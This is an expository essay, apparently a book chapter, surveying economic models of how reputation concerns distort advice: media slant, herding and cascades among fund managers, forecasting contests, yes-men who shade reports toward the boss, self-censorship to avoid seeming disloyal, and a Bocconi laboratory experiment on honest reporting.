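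Competition distinguishes the theories better. When readers all share the same belief, adding a second newspaper in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model lowers the price of news but does not change the slant, whereas in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model it reduces the slant. The comparison works only when readers agree. Both theories allow outlets to split a divided audience, with one leaning each way, so the existence of partisan news channels is little evidence for either theory. Under the reputational theory, the chance that readers find out the truth should also affect the slant, but the formula for $s$ in the other theory does not include it. The football picks are of interest because of this difference.

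A more direct test would be to tell readers how accurate a source is. Those who favour agreeable sources because they seem more accurate should then stop doing so, while those who enjoy agreement should continue. But Gentzkow and colleagues describe another reason why a sensible reader may want a slanted source. A voter who would abandon a party only over a serious scandal has no use for a newspaper that turns against it over every small one. That voter may prefer a paper that almost always endorses the party, because the rare occasions when it doesn't are worth acting on. This reader wants a summary that suits the decision, and would gain nothing from a paper that reported the opposite of what it found. The test would therefore have to use reports that could be false, rather than choices about what to leave out.

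The two motives can operate together, and the evidence here doesn't show how much of real media slant comes from each. If a paper stopped slanting, readers who want accurate news would pay more for it, while readers who enjoy being agreed with might cancel their subscriptions.

### Reports that change what people find out

Readers' chance of learning the truth often depends on what the editor prints, unlike in the cases so far. Lukyanov and Vlasova's expert could avoid being judged by recommending the safe option. Camara and Dupuis (2019), in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, add that the most respected experts may be best able to do this, because people listen to them.

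Suppose filmgoers think there is a 40% chance that an unknown director's film is good, and will go unless the chance drops below 20%. A critic sees it and likes it. If the critic's judgement is right 80% of the time, a bad review would cut the chance to 14%, nobody would go, and nobody would find out that the review was wrong. A critic whose judgement is right 65% of the time could cut it only to 26%. People would still see the film, so this critic does better to write an honest review. Camara and Dupuis call this the "Guru Effect". It hurts newcomers, whose work people already expect to be poor. Online reviews and rival critics weaken the effect by giving the public other ways to learn about a film.

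Gentzkow and Shapiro's case for competition depends on readers seeing more than one report, but many people see only one. *Media market structure and confirmatory news* (Panova, 2026) cites figures for Italian daily newspapers between 1992 and 2006, when the average share of a paper's readers who read no other paper ranged from 25% to 62%. In Panova's model, readers decide whether to buy from one outlet, both or neither, and adding a second outlet can make honest reporting harder.

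Suppose half of outlets are competent and always right, and the rest are right 75% of the time. If readers think the expected answer is 80% likely to be true, an outlet with no rival can be honest however rarely readers learn the truth, because they will keep buying it even after an unexpected report. With a rival, it can be honest only if readers have at least a 45% chance of learning the truth, because when the two outlets disagree and the truth stays hidden, readers keep only the one that gave the expected answer.

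At a prior of 85%, competition helps. A lone outlet would lose its readers after an unexpected report that they couldn't check, so it will be honest only if readers learn the truth at least 90% of the time. With two outlets, 71% is enough, because an outlet that prints something unexpected keeps its readers if its rival prints the same thing.

People who read widely still have to decide whom to trust, and when events don't settle the question they may have only their own judgement to go on. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2023) shows that a small bias in that judgement can lead them to trust a partisan source over a more accurate neutral one. A reader's own reasoning about the news might have a correlation of just 0.1 with the truth and 0.05 with whatever conservatives would like to be true. The reader knows that this reasoning is weak but believes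 it has no political lean. A perfectly accurate outlet would have a correlation of 0.1 with the reader's reasoning. An outlet that always printed the conservative position, regardless of the facts, would have a correlation of 0.05 with it, so the reader would conclude that the outlet's correlation with the truth was 0.5. A neutral outlet whose real correlation with the truth was 0.4 would seem less reliable. Reading both outlets for years needn't correct the mistake, because the reader keeps judging them with the same slightly biased reasoning.

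## Following other experts, and breaking from them

The experts discussed so far have mostly spoken without hearing one another. In practice, a fund manager can see where rival funds have invested, and an economist reads other forecasts before publishing a new one. An expert who speaks after others has to think about how their advice will look beside what has already been said.

Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argue in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who care about their standing in the labour market may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial evidence of their own. Economists call this reputational herding.

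### Sharing the blame

Suppose two fund managers decide, one after the other, whether to invest their clients' money in the same new industry. As with the analysts, half of all managers are able and are right 90% of the time, while the other half are guessing. The managers don't know which kind they are. Success and failure are equally likely beforehand, and everyone eventually learns whether the industry succeeded, even if neither manager invested.

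The first manager is in the same position as an analyst with an even prior, and can safely act on the signal. Suppose that signal is good and the first manager invests, but the second manager then gets a bad signal. The two signals are equally reliable on average, so they cancel out, and the chance of success is back to 50%.

Scharfstein and Stein's key assumption is that able managers tend to make the same mistakes. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) explains that able managers each see a piece of the same truth, while the others see unrelated noise. For example, able managers might all read the same excellent market research and then all be proved wrong by an unforeseeable recession. In the simplest version, two able managers always get the same signal, so if two managers disagree, at least one of them must be guessing.

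The table gives the second manager's reputation, which starts at 50%, if the evaluator expects both managers to act on their signals.

| Second manager's decision | Able managers err independently | Able managers get the same signal |
|---|---|---|
| Right, same as the first | 64% | 66% |
| Right, opposite to the first | 64% | 60% |
| Wrong, same as the first | 17% | 33% |
| Wrong, opposite to the first | 17% | 7% |

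In the right-hand column, a second manager with a bad signal can expect a reputation of about 50% after investing and 33% after refusing. The difference comes mostly from cases where the second manager's choice turns out to be wrong. Two managers who lose money together may both be able but unlucky, whereas one who misses a success that the other spotted looks like a guesser. Scharfstein and Stein call this effect "sharing the blame".

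The evaluator can work all this out, so neither the evaluator nor anyone else learns anything from the second manager's decision. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) describes a long line of managers who all imitate the first one, even if most of them have evidence that the investment will fail. A whole industry can then invest on the basis of one signal that had a 30% chance of being wrong.

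Strictly speaking, the theory predicts only that the second manager will ignore the second signal. Always doing the opposite of the first manager would reveal just as little as always copying. In a 2000 comment with the same title as the original paper, *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that Scharfstein and Stein avoid this ambiguity by assuming that managers choose whichever habit is better for their clients, which means investing after a good first signal.

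### Herding without shared mistakes

Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding occurs only if able managers make correlated errors. In the left-hand column of the table, the second manager's reputation depends only on being right. When the chance of success is 50%, investing and refusing are equally attractive, so the second manager loses nothing by being honest.

Ottaviani and Sørensen's comment shows that this tie depends on a special choice of parameters. Scharfstein and Stein assumed that able managers and guessers get good signals equally often, so managers learn nothing about their own ability from a signal. When signals are equally accurate about success and failure, this requires the prior probability of success to be exactly 50%. Even if the condition holds for the first manager, it can't hold for the second, who has learned something from the first manager's decision.

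Suppose instead that the prior is 55% and that errors are independent. Signals are still right 70% of the time on average. The investment gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails, so clients should want it only if the chance of success is above 60%. The first manager gets a good signal, which raises the probability of success to

$$\frac{0.55\times0.7}{0.55\times0.7+0.45\times0.3}\approx0.74$$

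and invests, with an average gain of about 0.35. The second manager's bad signal then returns the probability to 0.55. A client who knew both signals would refuse, since the investment now loses money on average:

$$0.55\times1-0.45\times1.5=-0.125$$

The second manager invests anyway, because the first manager's decision raised the prior to 74%, above the 70% limit for honest reports. If the evaluator expected honesty, a second manager with a bad signal could expect a reputation of about 43% after investing and 38% after refusing.

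As with the analyst's client, the harm arises because the clients could lose more than they could gain. The manager wants to invest whenever success is more likely than failure, but the clients need better odds than that. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that managers with independent signals of this kind behave just like investors whose possible gains and losses are equal.

If the first manager had refused, the probability would have fallen to 34%. That is still high enough for the second manager to be honest, so in this example managers copy investments but not refusals. With a prior a little below 50%, the reverse would be true. In a reply published the same year, Scharfstein and Stein proposed a stronger definition of herding, in which the second manager copies the first whatever the first one does. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen report in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* (2013)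 that independent errors can produce this stronger herding too.

Ottaviani and Sørensen also show that an even prior prevents herding only when there are two possible signals. If managers can also get a third, uninformative signal, and it is rare enough, the second manager again ignores the evidence. If enough managers decide in turn, a herd is certain to form eventually, whatever the prior.

Correlated errors still make herding more likely. Herding requires them when the managers' investments are unrelated, because the second manager learns nothing about the second investment from the first decision. But it is hard to see why able managers would make the same mistakes about unrelated investments.

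### Copying because others may be right

People also follow one another when they have no reputation to protect. In separate 1992 papers, Abhijit Banerjee and the team of Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch explained how this can happen among investors who want only to make money. Others' choices are evidence, and after a few similar choices this evidence can outweigh anything that one person knows privately. From then on everyone makes the same choice, which is called an informational cascade.

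Bikhchandani and Sharma illustrate this with investors who decide in turn, knowing what earlier investors did but not why. Suppose success and failure are equally likely, with equal gains and losses, and everyone's signals are right 70% of the time. Angela goes first and follows her signal. If she invests, Bob invests when his own signal is good and flips a coin when it is bad, because the two signals then cancel out. He therefore invests 85% of the time if the investment is good and 65% if it is bad.

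If both invest and Claire then gets a bad signal, the odds of success are

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.85}{0.65}\times\frac{0.3}{0.7}\approx1.31$$

or about 57%. Claire should invest in spite of her signal. Since she would have invested with a good signal too, David learns nothing from her decision and is in the same position that she was, as is everyone after him. There is a better than 93% chance that a cascade has begun by the time four people have decided. With these signals, about a quarter of cascades settle on the wrong choice, which is only slightly better than Angela's 30% chance of being wrong on her own.

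If Claire refused, later investors could infer that her signal was bad and would be better informed, but her own investment decision would be worse. A small piece of public news can also reverse a cascade, because everyone knows how little evidence supports it.

The second manager in the previous example also treats the first one's decision as evidence, so the two kinds of herding can look alike. But the second manager follows the first and invests at a 55% chance of success, while a second investor risking their own money would refuse because the investment needs a 60% chance to break even.

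Concern for reputation can also keep information flowing that a cascade would have cut off. If the prior is 50%, errors are independent and the possible gain is larger than the loss, an owner who decides second should invest whatever their own signal, so those who decide later learn nothing from that choice. A manager in the same position who cares only about looking able has no reason not to act on the signal. Doing so informs those who decide later, though at the expense of the manager's client.

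Telling later investors about earlier signals would prevent most bad cascades, because the combined evidence of a hundred people is nearly always right. Sharing signals would not help the second manager's clients, because the second manager already knows the first manager's signal from the first manager's decision.

Rising prices can also prevent a cascade. If Angela's purchase raises the price of a share enough to reflect what her decision revealed, Bob goes back to relying on his own signal. Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky found that price changes prevent cascades when investors are uncertain only about what the share is worth. If investors are also unsure how well informed other buyers are, they can still herd. Bikhchandani and Sharma say it is unclear how much price changes would reduce reputational herding.

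### Prizes for standing out

Some experts have good reason to disagree with everyone else. The *Wall Street Journal* runs a regular forecasting contest and usually publishes an article about the winner, who has to share the attention if fifty others made the same forecast.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, analyse a contest in which the most accurate of a very large number of forecasters share a prize. The economist from earlier has a private reading of the data that points to 6% growth when everyone expects 2%, and a best estimate of 4%. Suppose the general expectation and the private readings are each typically off by about 2 percentage points (their standard deviation). If all the other economists are honest, forecasting 4.2% instead of 4% lowers this economist's chance of being exactly right by about 1%. But if growth is 4.2%, about 10% fewer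 rivals will have forecast it correctly than if growth were 4%. Each winner's share of the prize is therefore larger, because most rivals' forecasts are still close to 2%.

If everyone exaggerates, rivals are more spread out and there is less to gain from moving further. In equilibrium, the weight each forecaster puts on the private reading is

$$C=\frac{\sqrt{\tau^2+4\nu\tau}-\tau}{2\nu}$$

where $\tau$ is the precision of the reading and $\nu$ is the precision of the general expectation (precision is one divided by the variance). When the two are equal, $C$ is about 0.62, compared with 0.5 for an honest forecast, and the economist forecasts 4.5%.

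A reader who knows the economist is trying to win a contest can work backwards from 4.5% to the original reading of 6%, but a reader who takes 4.5% as the economist's best estimate will be too optimistic. By contrast, when experts care only about their reputation, even a sophisticated reader gets only a coarse message. Laster and colleagues found in 1999 that forecasters in a contest will spread out their forecasts for strategic reasons even when they all have the same information.

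An employer can create a similar prize without running a contest. A bank that already has one able economist may gain little from a second, so economists can earn most by being the only able one available. Consider again the second manager with a bad signal and a 55% chance of success. If what matters is the probability that the second manager is able and the first is not, refusing gives 27% and investing 19%. The second manager now tells the truth. (Rivalry made no difference earlier because those experts spoke without hearing each other.)

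Wanting to be seen as the only able expert can also make experts disagree too often. Suppose that able managers always get the same signal and that the prior is 40%. The first manager invests, and the second also has a good signal. If the evaluator expects honesty, the second manager does slightly better by refusing, which gives a 20% chance of being the only able one, than by investing, which gives 19%. *Herding and anti-herding* (Effinger and Polborn, 2001) shows that when being the only able expert is valuable enough, the second expert may oppose the first regardless of the evidence.

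### Confidence as a sign of ability

Experts who know they are good are less inclined to follow others. Brett Trueman showed in 1994 that such experts try to distinguish themselves, and Avery and Judith Chevalier later extended the idea to experts who have only a rough sense of their ability.

Go back to a 50% prior and suppose that some managers have private reasons to think they are probably able. A second manager who copies the first keeps a reputation of 50%. One who contradicts the first reveals some self-confidence, but also reveals a conflicting signal, which is a bad sign. Using Ottaviani and Sørensen's formulas with the numbers above, the confidence outweighs the conflict in these cases:

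| Confident manager's chance of being able | Able managers err independently | Able managers get the same signal |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 60% | Copies | Copies |
| About 60% to 67% | May contradict | Copies |
| Above 67% | May contradict | May contradict |

In the middle row, correlated errors do determine whether a herd forms. Even a slight hint about their own ability breaks the tie that let managers be honest at a 50% prior. Once confident managers start to contradict the first manager, some less confident ones imitate them, even when agreeing would serve their clients better.

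Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, study managers who know how good their information is but whose evaluators never learn the right answer. Newspapers in that position lean toward what readers expect, but these managers exaggerate because boldness suggests ability, as it does for economists whose clients expect a best estimate. Suppose a good economist's reading deserves 80% of the weight in the final estimate and a poor economist's deserves 20%. The poor economist's raw readings vary more around 2%, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points compared with the good economist's 2.2. But the poor economist gives those readings little weight, so the poor economist's best estimates vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points compared with 1.8.

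In Prendergast and Stole's model, managers make repeated decisions about the same question. They start boldly and later become reluctant to change course, because a change would suggest that their earlier information was poor. Avery and Chevalier predict the opposite pattern, in which young managers know little about their own ability and play safe, while older ones know more about it and are willing to stand out. Which model fits a profession better depends on how soon its members learn how good they are, and on whether they keep returning to the same question or face new ones. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite field studies in which older forecasters and fund managers were bolder than younger ones.

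Decision makers may also want to look competent. In Levy (2004), *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, competent decision makers need advice less, so following it can look like weakness. Decision makers therefore contradict advice and general opinion too often, and some avoid asking for advice even when it is free. An adviser who cares only about getting the right decision then has a reason to distort the advice to offset the decision maker's tendency to contradict it.

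### When caution wins

Experts have the most reason to follow others when they are unsure of their own ability and their pay depends on how accurate they seem in absolute terms. The incentive is stronger still when able experts tend to make the same mistakes. Experts have reason to dissent when being right alone brings a large reward, or when they know they are able and evaluators treat boldness as a sign of ability.

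Most forecasters face some of both pressures. Marinovic and colleagues combine them in one model, for forecasters who don't know their own ability and all publish at the same time. They write $\theta$ for the weight of reputation relative to the contest. Forecasters exaggerate when $\theta$ is below

$$\theta^*=\frac{\tau\nu}{2(\tau+\nu)}$$

and are too cautious when it is above. They report their best estimates only if $\theta$ happens to equal $\theta^*$. More precise private readings raise the threshold, so better-informed forecasters exaggerate under a wider range of incentives.

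In the growth example $\theta^*$ is 1/16, a number that is useful only for comparison with other values of $\theta$. The economist whose reading is 6% would publish the following:

| Weight on reputation, $\theta$ | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 (contest only) | 4.5% |
| 1/16 | 4.0% |
| 1/8 | 3.5% |
| Just below 1/4 | Just above 2.0% |

At 1/4 or above, the reader cannot recover the exact reading, and forecasts become coarse, as they are when only reputation matters. Below 1/4, the reader can recover it, but only if they know the forecaster's incentives. A forecast of 3.5% could reflect a reading of 6% from a cautious economist, 5% from an honest one, or about 4.4% from one who wants to win a contest.

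## Agreeing with the boss, and avoiding views that look biased

Forecasters publish for anyone to read, and events eventually show who was right. But an employee often reports to one supervisor, who already has an opinion about the question and may never learn the right answer. Prendergast's theory of yes-men is about employees in this position.

### Paying for a match

Suppose a manager has a rough idea of how many staff a new warehouse needs and asks a worker to study the question. A careful study takes effort that the manager can't see, and nobody will ever find out whether a different number would have been better. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains that in Prendergast's model the manager can compare the worker's answer only with the manager's own estimate. (People who rate an AI model's answers without being able to check them have a similar problem.) The manager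 therefore pays a bonus that shrinks the further the worker's answer is from that estimate.

This would work well if the worker did not know what the manager thought. Both are estimating the same thing, so a careful study will usually come closer to the manager's estimate than a careless one.

Now suppose the study gives 100, but a remark in a meeting suggests that the manager thinks 80. The worker has two clues to the manager's estimate, the study and the remark. Write $s$ for the typical error of the study, $b$ for that of the manager's estimate, and $h$ for the typical error of the hint as a guide to what the manager thinks (all standard deviations). If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and nobody knows anything else about the warehouse, the worker's best guess at the manager's number is

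$$w\times100+(1-w)\times80,\qquad\text{where}\qquad w=\frac{h^2}{s^2+b^2+h^2}$$

With errors of 6, 8 and 10, the two clues deserve equal weight, so the worker reports 90. But the worker thinks 90 staff is too few. The manager's opinion is some evidence about the warehouse, but counting it properly would lower the worker's own estimate only to about 96.

If the manager does think 80 and takes the 90 for an honest measurement, the warehouse will get about 86 staff, instead of the 93 it would have gotten from an honest report of 100. A manager who recognizes the shading can double the report's distance from 80 and get back to 100, but the result is exact only because the hint was exactly right. The manager doesn't know what the worker heard, and hints are usually off by 10 or so. After the correction, the worker's measurement has a typical error of 11.7 instead of 6, so it is less accurate than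 the manager's own rough estimate.

### Effort or honesty

A bigger bonus won't stop the shading, because the worker's best report is 90 whatever the bonus is worth. Even a worker with a perfect study would report only 92.

The hint also weakens the incentive to work. Suppose the bonus falls by $10 times the square of the gap, and a careless study has a typical error of 10. A worker who knows nothing about the manager's opinion then earns an extra $640 on average by taking care. A worker who has heard the hint earns only $121 more by taking care, because the hint already helps narrow the gap.

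A worker on a fixed salary has no reason to misreport the study, but also no reason to put effort into it. The table compares the results, assuming the manager corrects the report for any shading and combines it with the original estimate.

| What the worker does | Typical error of the measurement, as the manager receives it | Typical error of the manager's final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Careful study, honest report | 6 | 4.8 |
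| Careful study, shaded report (bonus) | 11.7 | 6.6 |
| Careless study, honest report (salary) | 10 | 6.2 |

In this example the manager learns more from the careless worker and doesn't have to pay the bonus. If a careless study were off by 15, the bonus would produce the better estimate, and the manager would have to decide whether the improvement was worth the money. Prendergast concludes more generally that firms may do best to give up incentive pay so that their workers stay honest. This argument for fixed salaries holds even for workers who don't mind risk, whereas economists often explain such salaries by workers' dislike of risk.

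Prendergast also concludes that the desire to conform is likely to make decisions more centralized. When the manager only has time to decide alone or leave the matter to the worker, delegating to an honest and careful worker reduces the typical error from 8 to 6. If the worker shades the number toward the manager's opinion, the typical error is 7.1, so delegating helps much less.

The conflict between effort and honesty may not be inevitable. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) show that well-designed "integrity contracts" can secure both. In the warehouse example, the manager could ask for the study's result and the hint separately, work out the 90, and base the bonus on that. The worker would then gain nothing by misstating either number. But a worker who reported 90 for both would get the same bonus as an honest one, and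 some might do so to avoid admitting that they had studied the boss.

### Bosses who make their views known

A manager in Prendergast's model should keep their opinion private until the subordinate has reported. Overcoming Bias objects that real bosses of yes-men usually make sure everyone knows what they think.

The post suggests that bosses let workers know their estimates in advance because they have bosses too. If a director can't check the warehouse estimate either, they may judge the manager by whether the staff agree with it. The manager may look incompetent if the worker says 100 and the manager says 80, so it is safer for the manager to let the worker know about the 80 first. The manager also has to seem open to dissent, since agreement obtained by obvious pressure wouldn't impress anyone. The director may prefer not to look too closely at how the agreement came about, perhaps because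 they hired the manager.

This account is plausible, but the post includes no data to support it. One commenter reports working in places where disagreeing with management was fashionable, perhaps because engineers like to look cleverer than their bosses.

Competition for promotion can have a similar effect. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins find that competing employees agree too much with their supervisor when the supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little information arrives afterwards. A firm may respond by increasing the pay rise that comes with promotion, whereas in Prendergast's model the firm may weaken incentives.

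Firms can't easily solve the problem by having senior managers check bosses' decisions. In *Favoritism in Organizations*, Prendergast and Topel consider bosses who reward their favourites. Checking their decisions directly risks turning the bosses themselves into yes-men. Prendergast and Topel argue that firms may do better to make pay depend less on performance, or to follow bureaucratic rules.

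### Honest advice that sounds disloyal

People also hold back advice because of what it might suggest about their loyalties. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) gives the example of a Cold War foreign policy analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but was not soft on communism and did not want to seem so.

Suppose a minister has to decide how far to relax relations with Cuba, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before any evidence comes in, relaxing them is as likely to help the country as to harm it. Everyone knows that the analyst's evidence on this is right 80% of the time, so the analyst's competence is not in question. But the minister thinks there is only a 50% chance that the analyst is loyal, meaning that the analyst wants what the minister wants. Otherwise the analyst is a communist sympathiser who wants relations as relaxed as possible, whatever the evidence. After the decision,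 everyone learns whether relaxing relations was the right policy. The minister then faces a similar decision with the same analyst.

We can solve this by starting with the later decision, when the analyst no longer has a reputation to protect. A loyal analyst is therefore honest, and a sympathiser always says "relax". If the advice is "don't relax", the minister knows it comes from a loyal analyst and puts the chance that relaxing is right at 20%. If the advice is "relax", the minister puts that chance at 60% when the analyst's reputation for loyalty is 50%, and at about 75% when it is 90%. So a loyal analyst wants to be thought loyal simply to be believed.

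Now go back to the earlier decision, and suppose that both kinds of analyst behave in the same way there. An analyst who says "don't relax" must be loyal, so their reputation rises to 100%. If the analyst says "relax" and events prove this wrong, it falls to 17%. If events prove it right, the reputation becomes

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times1}\approx0.44$$

The analyst gave correct advice but is now less trusted, because when relaxing is the right policy, a sympathiser is certain to recommend it, while a loyal analyst does so only 80% of the time. By contrast, a correct forecast raised the stock analyst's reputation for competence. Morris proves that whenever the first round of advice is at all informative to the minister, the suspect recommendation damages the adviser's reputation whether or not it turns out to be correct.

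A loyal analyst with evidence for relaxing has to choose between helping with this decision and being believed about the next one. In this example, if the harm from a mistake grows with the square of its size and a sympathiser cares equally about both decisions, the loyal analyst can remain completely honest until the later decision matters to them about 12 times as much as the earlier one. So an analyst who expects to advise on war one day might well keep quiet about a minor trade rule.

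### How the advice becomes worthless

Once loyal analysts start to hold back, they have more reason to do so. Suppose they now say "relax" only half the time when their evidence supports it. The minister now learns little from "don't relax", after which the chance that relaxing is right is 40% instead of 20%. "Relax" raises it only to 56%, because a larger share of those who say it are sympathisers. Hiding the evidence therefore does about a third as much harm to the current decision as before. A correct recommendation to relax also now cuts the analyst's reputation to 29% instead of 44%.

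Sympathisers also gain less by saying "relax", since the minister hardly reacts to it, and some will start saying "don't relax" to look loyal. Morris proves that if loyal analysts care enough about the future, the minister learns nothing from the first round of advice about either Cuba or the analyst's loyalty.

A minister who understands these incentives gives the advice "don't relax" less weight and decides with less information, but isn't pushed toward a hard line on average.

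The minister may still benefit from judging analysts by their advice. Sympathisers may moderate what they say, and the minister learns whom to trust next time. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss from evidence that loyal analysts withhold. The minister gains if loyal analysts stay honest, but if the first round of advice becomes worthless, the minister gets neither benefit and would have done better to ignore that advice when judging loyalty.

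The result depends on everyone knowing which way a disloyal analyst would lean. If the minister feared hard-liners as much as sympathisers, neither recommendation would be safer and loyal analysts could be honest, though if they could also give answers in between, they would favour the middle ones. Honest advice would also be safe if the disloyal analyst were a saboteur who always wanted the wrong policy, because correct advice would then be a sign of loyalty.

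Longer careers can make advisers more or less honest. An honest adviser eventually earns a good reputation anyway, but a patient adviser also loses little by distorting advice on a few early decisions to earn it sooner. Morris finds cases in which even an extremely patient loyal adviser can't give informative advice.

### Self-censorship

Morris's model develops an argument that the economist Glenn Loury made in 1994 in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse*. Loury observes that the people most faithful to a community's values are mostly also those who most want to stay in good standing with it. If the community shuns anyone who says certain things, faithful members will avoid saying them. Those who say them anyway are then less likely to be faithful, so listeners have good reason to suspect them.

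One of Loury's examples is the 1980s campaign for American universities to sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. Suppose that 80 of 100 university presidents are committed opponents of apartheid and 20 don't much care, and that half of each group think selling the shares is a mistake. If all 50 doubters say so, 40 of them are committed opponents of apartheid, which is the same proportion as among all the presidents. A president who voices doubts is therefore no more likely than any other to care little about apartheid.

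But suppose students start to treat doubters as obstacles to the cause. The committed presidents mind this more, so perhaps 5 of their 40 doubters still speak up, along with 8 of the 10 who don't much care. Committed opponents of apartheid then make up only 38% of the remaining critics, so the students have made their suspicion accurate by acting on it.

Loury compares this to Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. Moderates keep quiet for fear of being taken for extremists, so public debate can become more polarized than the public. Policies may also go ahead without proper scrutiny. Loury argues that universities often acted without much discussion of what the sanctions on South Africa would do, not that the sanctions were a mistake.

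A speaker can't dispel suspicion of bias by declaring good intentions, since people with bad intentions would say the same thing. Loury gives the example of "some of my best friends are...", which listeners now take mainly as a sign that a biased remark will follow.

A well-known record can make it safer to take a position that looks biased. Loury says that Richard Nixon, who had long been a fierce anti-communist, had "natural cover" when he changed American policy toward China. Morris's formulas give the same result. If the minister starts out 95% sure that the Cuba analyst is loyal, the minister is still 94% sure after the analyst recommends better relations and turns out to be right.

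But a good record doesn't always protect a speaker. In 1988 Philipp Jenninger, the president of the West German parliament, gave a speech on the fiftieth anniversary of the Nazi pogrom of November 1938. He described bluntly how attractive Hitler's successes had seemed to ordinary Germans. Jenninger was a lifelong opponent of Nazism and a strong supporter of Israel, and nobody accused him of antisemitism, yet he had to resign. Loury admits that the case doesn't quite fit the theory. Some of Jenninger's critics may have known what he believed, but thought they had to punish him so that real neo-Nazis would not feel free to talk in the same way.

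### One silence, three possible motives

An official in the 1980s might hate apartheid but have evidence that sanctions would do black South Africans more harm than good. The South African government makes the same argument. The minister favours sanctions, most people expect them to help, and their effects will be hard to measure.

The official might keep quiet to look competent, to match the minister's opinion or to avoid looking like a friend of apartheid. An outsider who sees only the silence can't tell which motive is behind it. Each motive would lead the official to respond differently if the circumstances changed, which makes it possible to tell them apart.

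| Change | Wants to look competent | Wants to match the minister | Wants to look unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events will soon show whether sanctions work | More willing to report the evidence | Still keeps quiet | Still loses trust by reporting it, even if proved right |
| The minister privately comes to doubt sanctions | Changes little if events will settle the question | Reports the evidence | Still risks looking like a friend of apartheid |
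| The official is a famous opponent of apartheid | Still keeps quiet | Still keeps quiet | Much freer to report the evidence |

Wanting to look competent is clearly different from wanting to match the minister's view only if the truth will come out. If it stays hidden, a minister who is fairly sure that sanctions work will tend to think an official who agrees is better informed, just as readers tend to think better of newspapers that share their views. Either motive then leads the official to lean toward the minister's view.

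A reputation for being unbiased is easier to distinguish, because the official can damage it by giving correct advice. The case of the South African politician Helen Suzman is hard to reconcile with the idea of natural cover. She spent her career fighting apartheid but opposed sanctions because she thought they would do more harm than good. According to Loury, American activists did not take her seriously. They may not have known her record, or may have cared more about keeping the movement united than about her beliefs.

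Most officials have more than one of these motives. If events will soon show what sanctions do, an official who opposes them on strong evidence may gain a reputation for competence but lose one for being on the right side. This could partly explain why experts don't always take the safe position. Chen and Ishida (2014), in *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*, note that apparently politically incorrect behaviour often comes from professionals and experts.

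The minister in this case also has a problem, since a friend of apartheid would give the same advice. Morris's model applies to judgements the minister cannot check. If the official can later prove what the evidence was, the minister can punish lies instead of unwelcome conclusions, and concern for reputation then gives the official a reason to tell the truth.

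## Evidence from laboratories, analysts and forecasters

An outsider can't tell whether experts have distorted their advice without knowing what their own evidence showed, and real forecasters rarely reveal that. Meloso and colleagues therefore ran an experiment at Bocconi University in Milan in which they controlled what evidence each participant received.

### Balls inside balls

Each ball in the experiment had a coloured shell that hid a coloured core. The shell represented the expert's signal and the core represented the truth. One participant, the reporter, saw the shell of a ball and told another, the evaluator, whether it was blue or orange. The ball was equally likely to come from either of two urns. In the informative urn every shell matched its core, while in the other urn the shell's colour was unrelated to the core's. Neither participant knew which urn the ball came from.

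After hearing the report, the evaluator saw the core and estimated the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. Reporters earned more when this estimate was high, and evaluators earned more when it was accurate. Reporters who saw a blue shell had to say so, but those who saw an orange one could lie. Before each draw, reporters chose either to report honestly or to say "blue" whatever color they saw.

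Each urn held ten balls. Six of the ten had blue cores in half the rounds and eight did in the other half, so the prior for blue was 60% or 80%. At the 60% prior, the informative urn had four balls with orange shells, all with orange cores. The other urn had five balls with orange shells, two of them with orange cores. A reporter who saw an orange shell could work out that six of the nine orange-shelled balls had orange cores, and so had good reason to be honest if the evaluator expected honesty. At the 80% prior, only three of the seven orange-shelled balls had orange cores. Honesty can be an equilibrium in this game only up to a prior of 75%, which is also the average accuracy of the signals.

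The experiment had 94 participants, who each played 64 rounds in the same role and changed partners every round. The results below come from the second half, when everyone had already played 16 rounds at each prior.

### Honest reporters and habitual liars

Reporters chose the honest plan 49% of the time at the 60% prior and 37% at the 80% prior. The difference is statistically significant and in the direction the theory predicts. But the theory allows everyone to be honest at 60% and nobody at 80%, so the drop could have been much larger.

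About 41% of reporters mostly lied at both the 60% and 80% priors, and about 30% were mostly honest at both. Only 15%, or about seven people, were mostly honest at 60% and mostly lied at 80%. Lying at both priors is also an equilibrium, but honesty at both is not. It cost those reporters money at the 80% prior, where a reporter with an orange shell could raise the evaluator's estimate by about 10 percentage points on average by lying. Meloso and colleagues suggest that some people dislike lying. At the 60% prior, honesty paid better by only about 2 points, so the liars there lost very little.

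Evaluators also made a mistake. The table compares their average estimates with what they should have concluded from reporters' actual behavior.

| Report and core | 60% prior: estimate | 60% prior: correct | 80% prior: estimate | 80% prior: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue", blue core | 54% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| "Blue", orange core | 35% | 40% | 30% | 44% |
| "Orange", orange core | 59% | 67% | 59% | 67% |
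| "Orange", blue core | 15% | 0% | 17% | 0% |

The estimates are in roughly the right order. For "blue" reports, the evaluators' largest error was their 30% estimate for a wrong report at the 80% prior. Many reporters lied at that prior, so a wrong "blue" report gave little information about the urn, but evaluators treated it as strong evidence against the reporter. Their estimates are consistent with a belief that reporters were more honest at the 80% prior than at the 60% prior, when in fact they were less honest.

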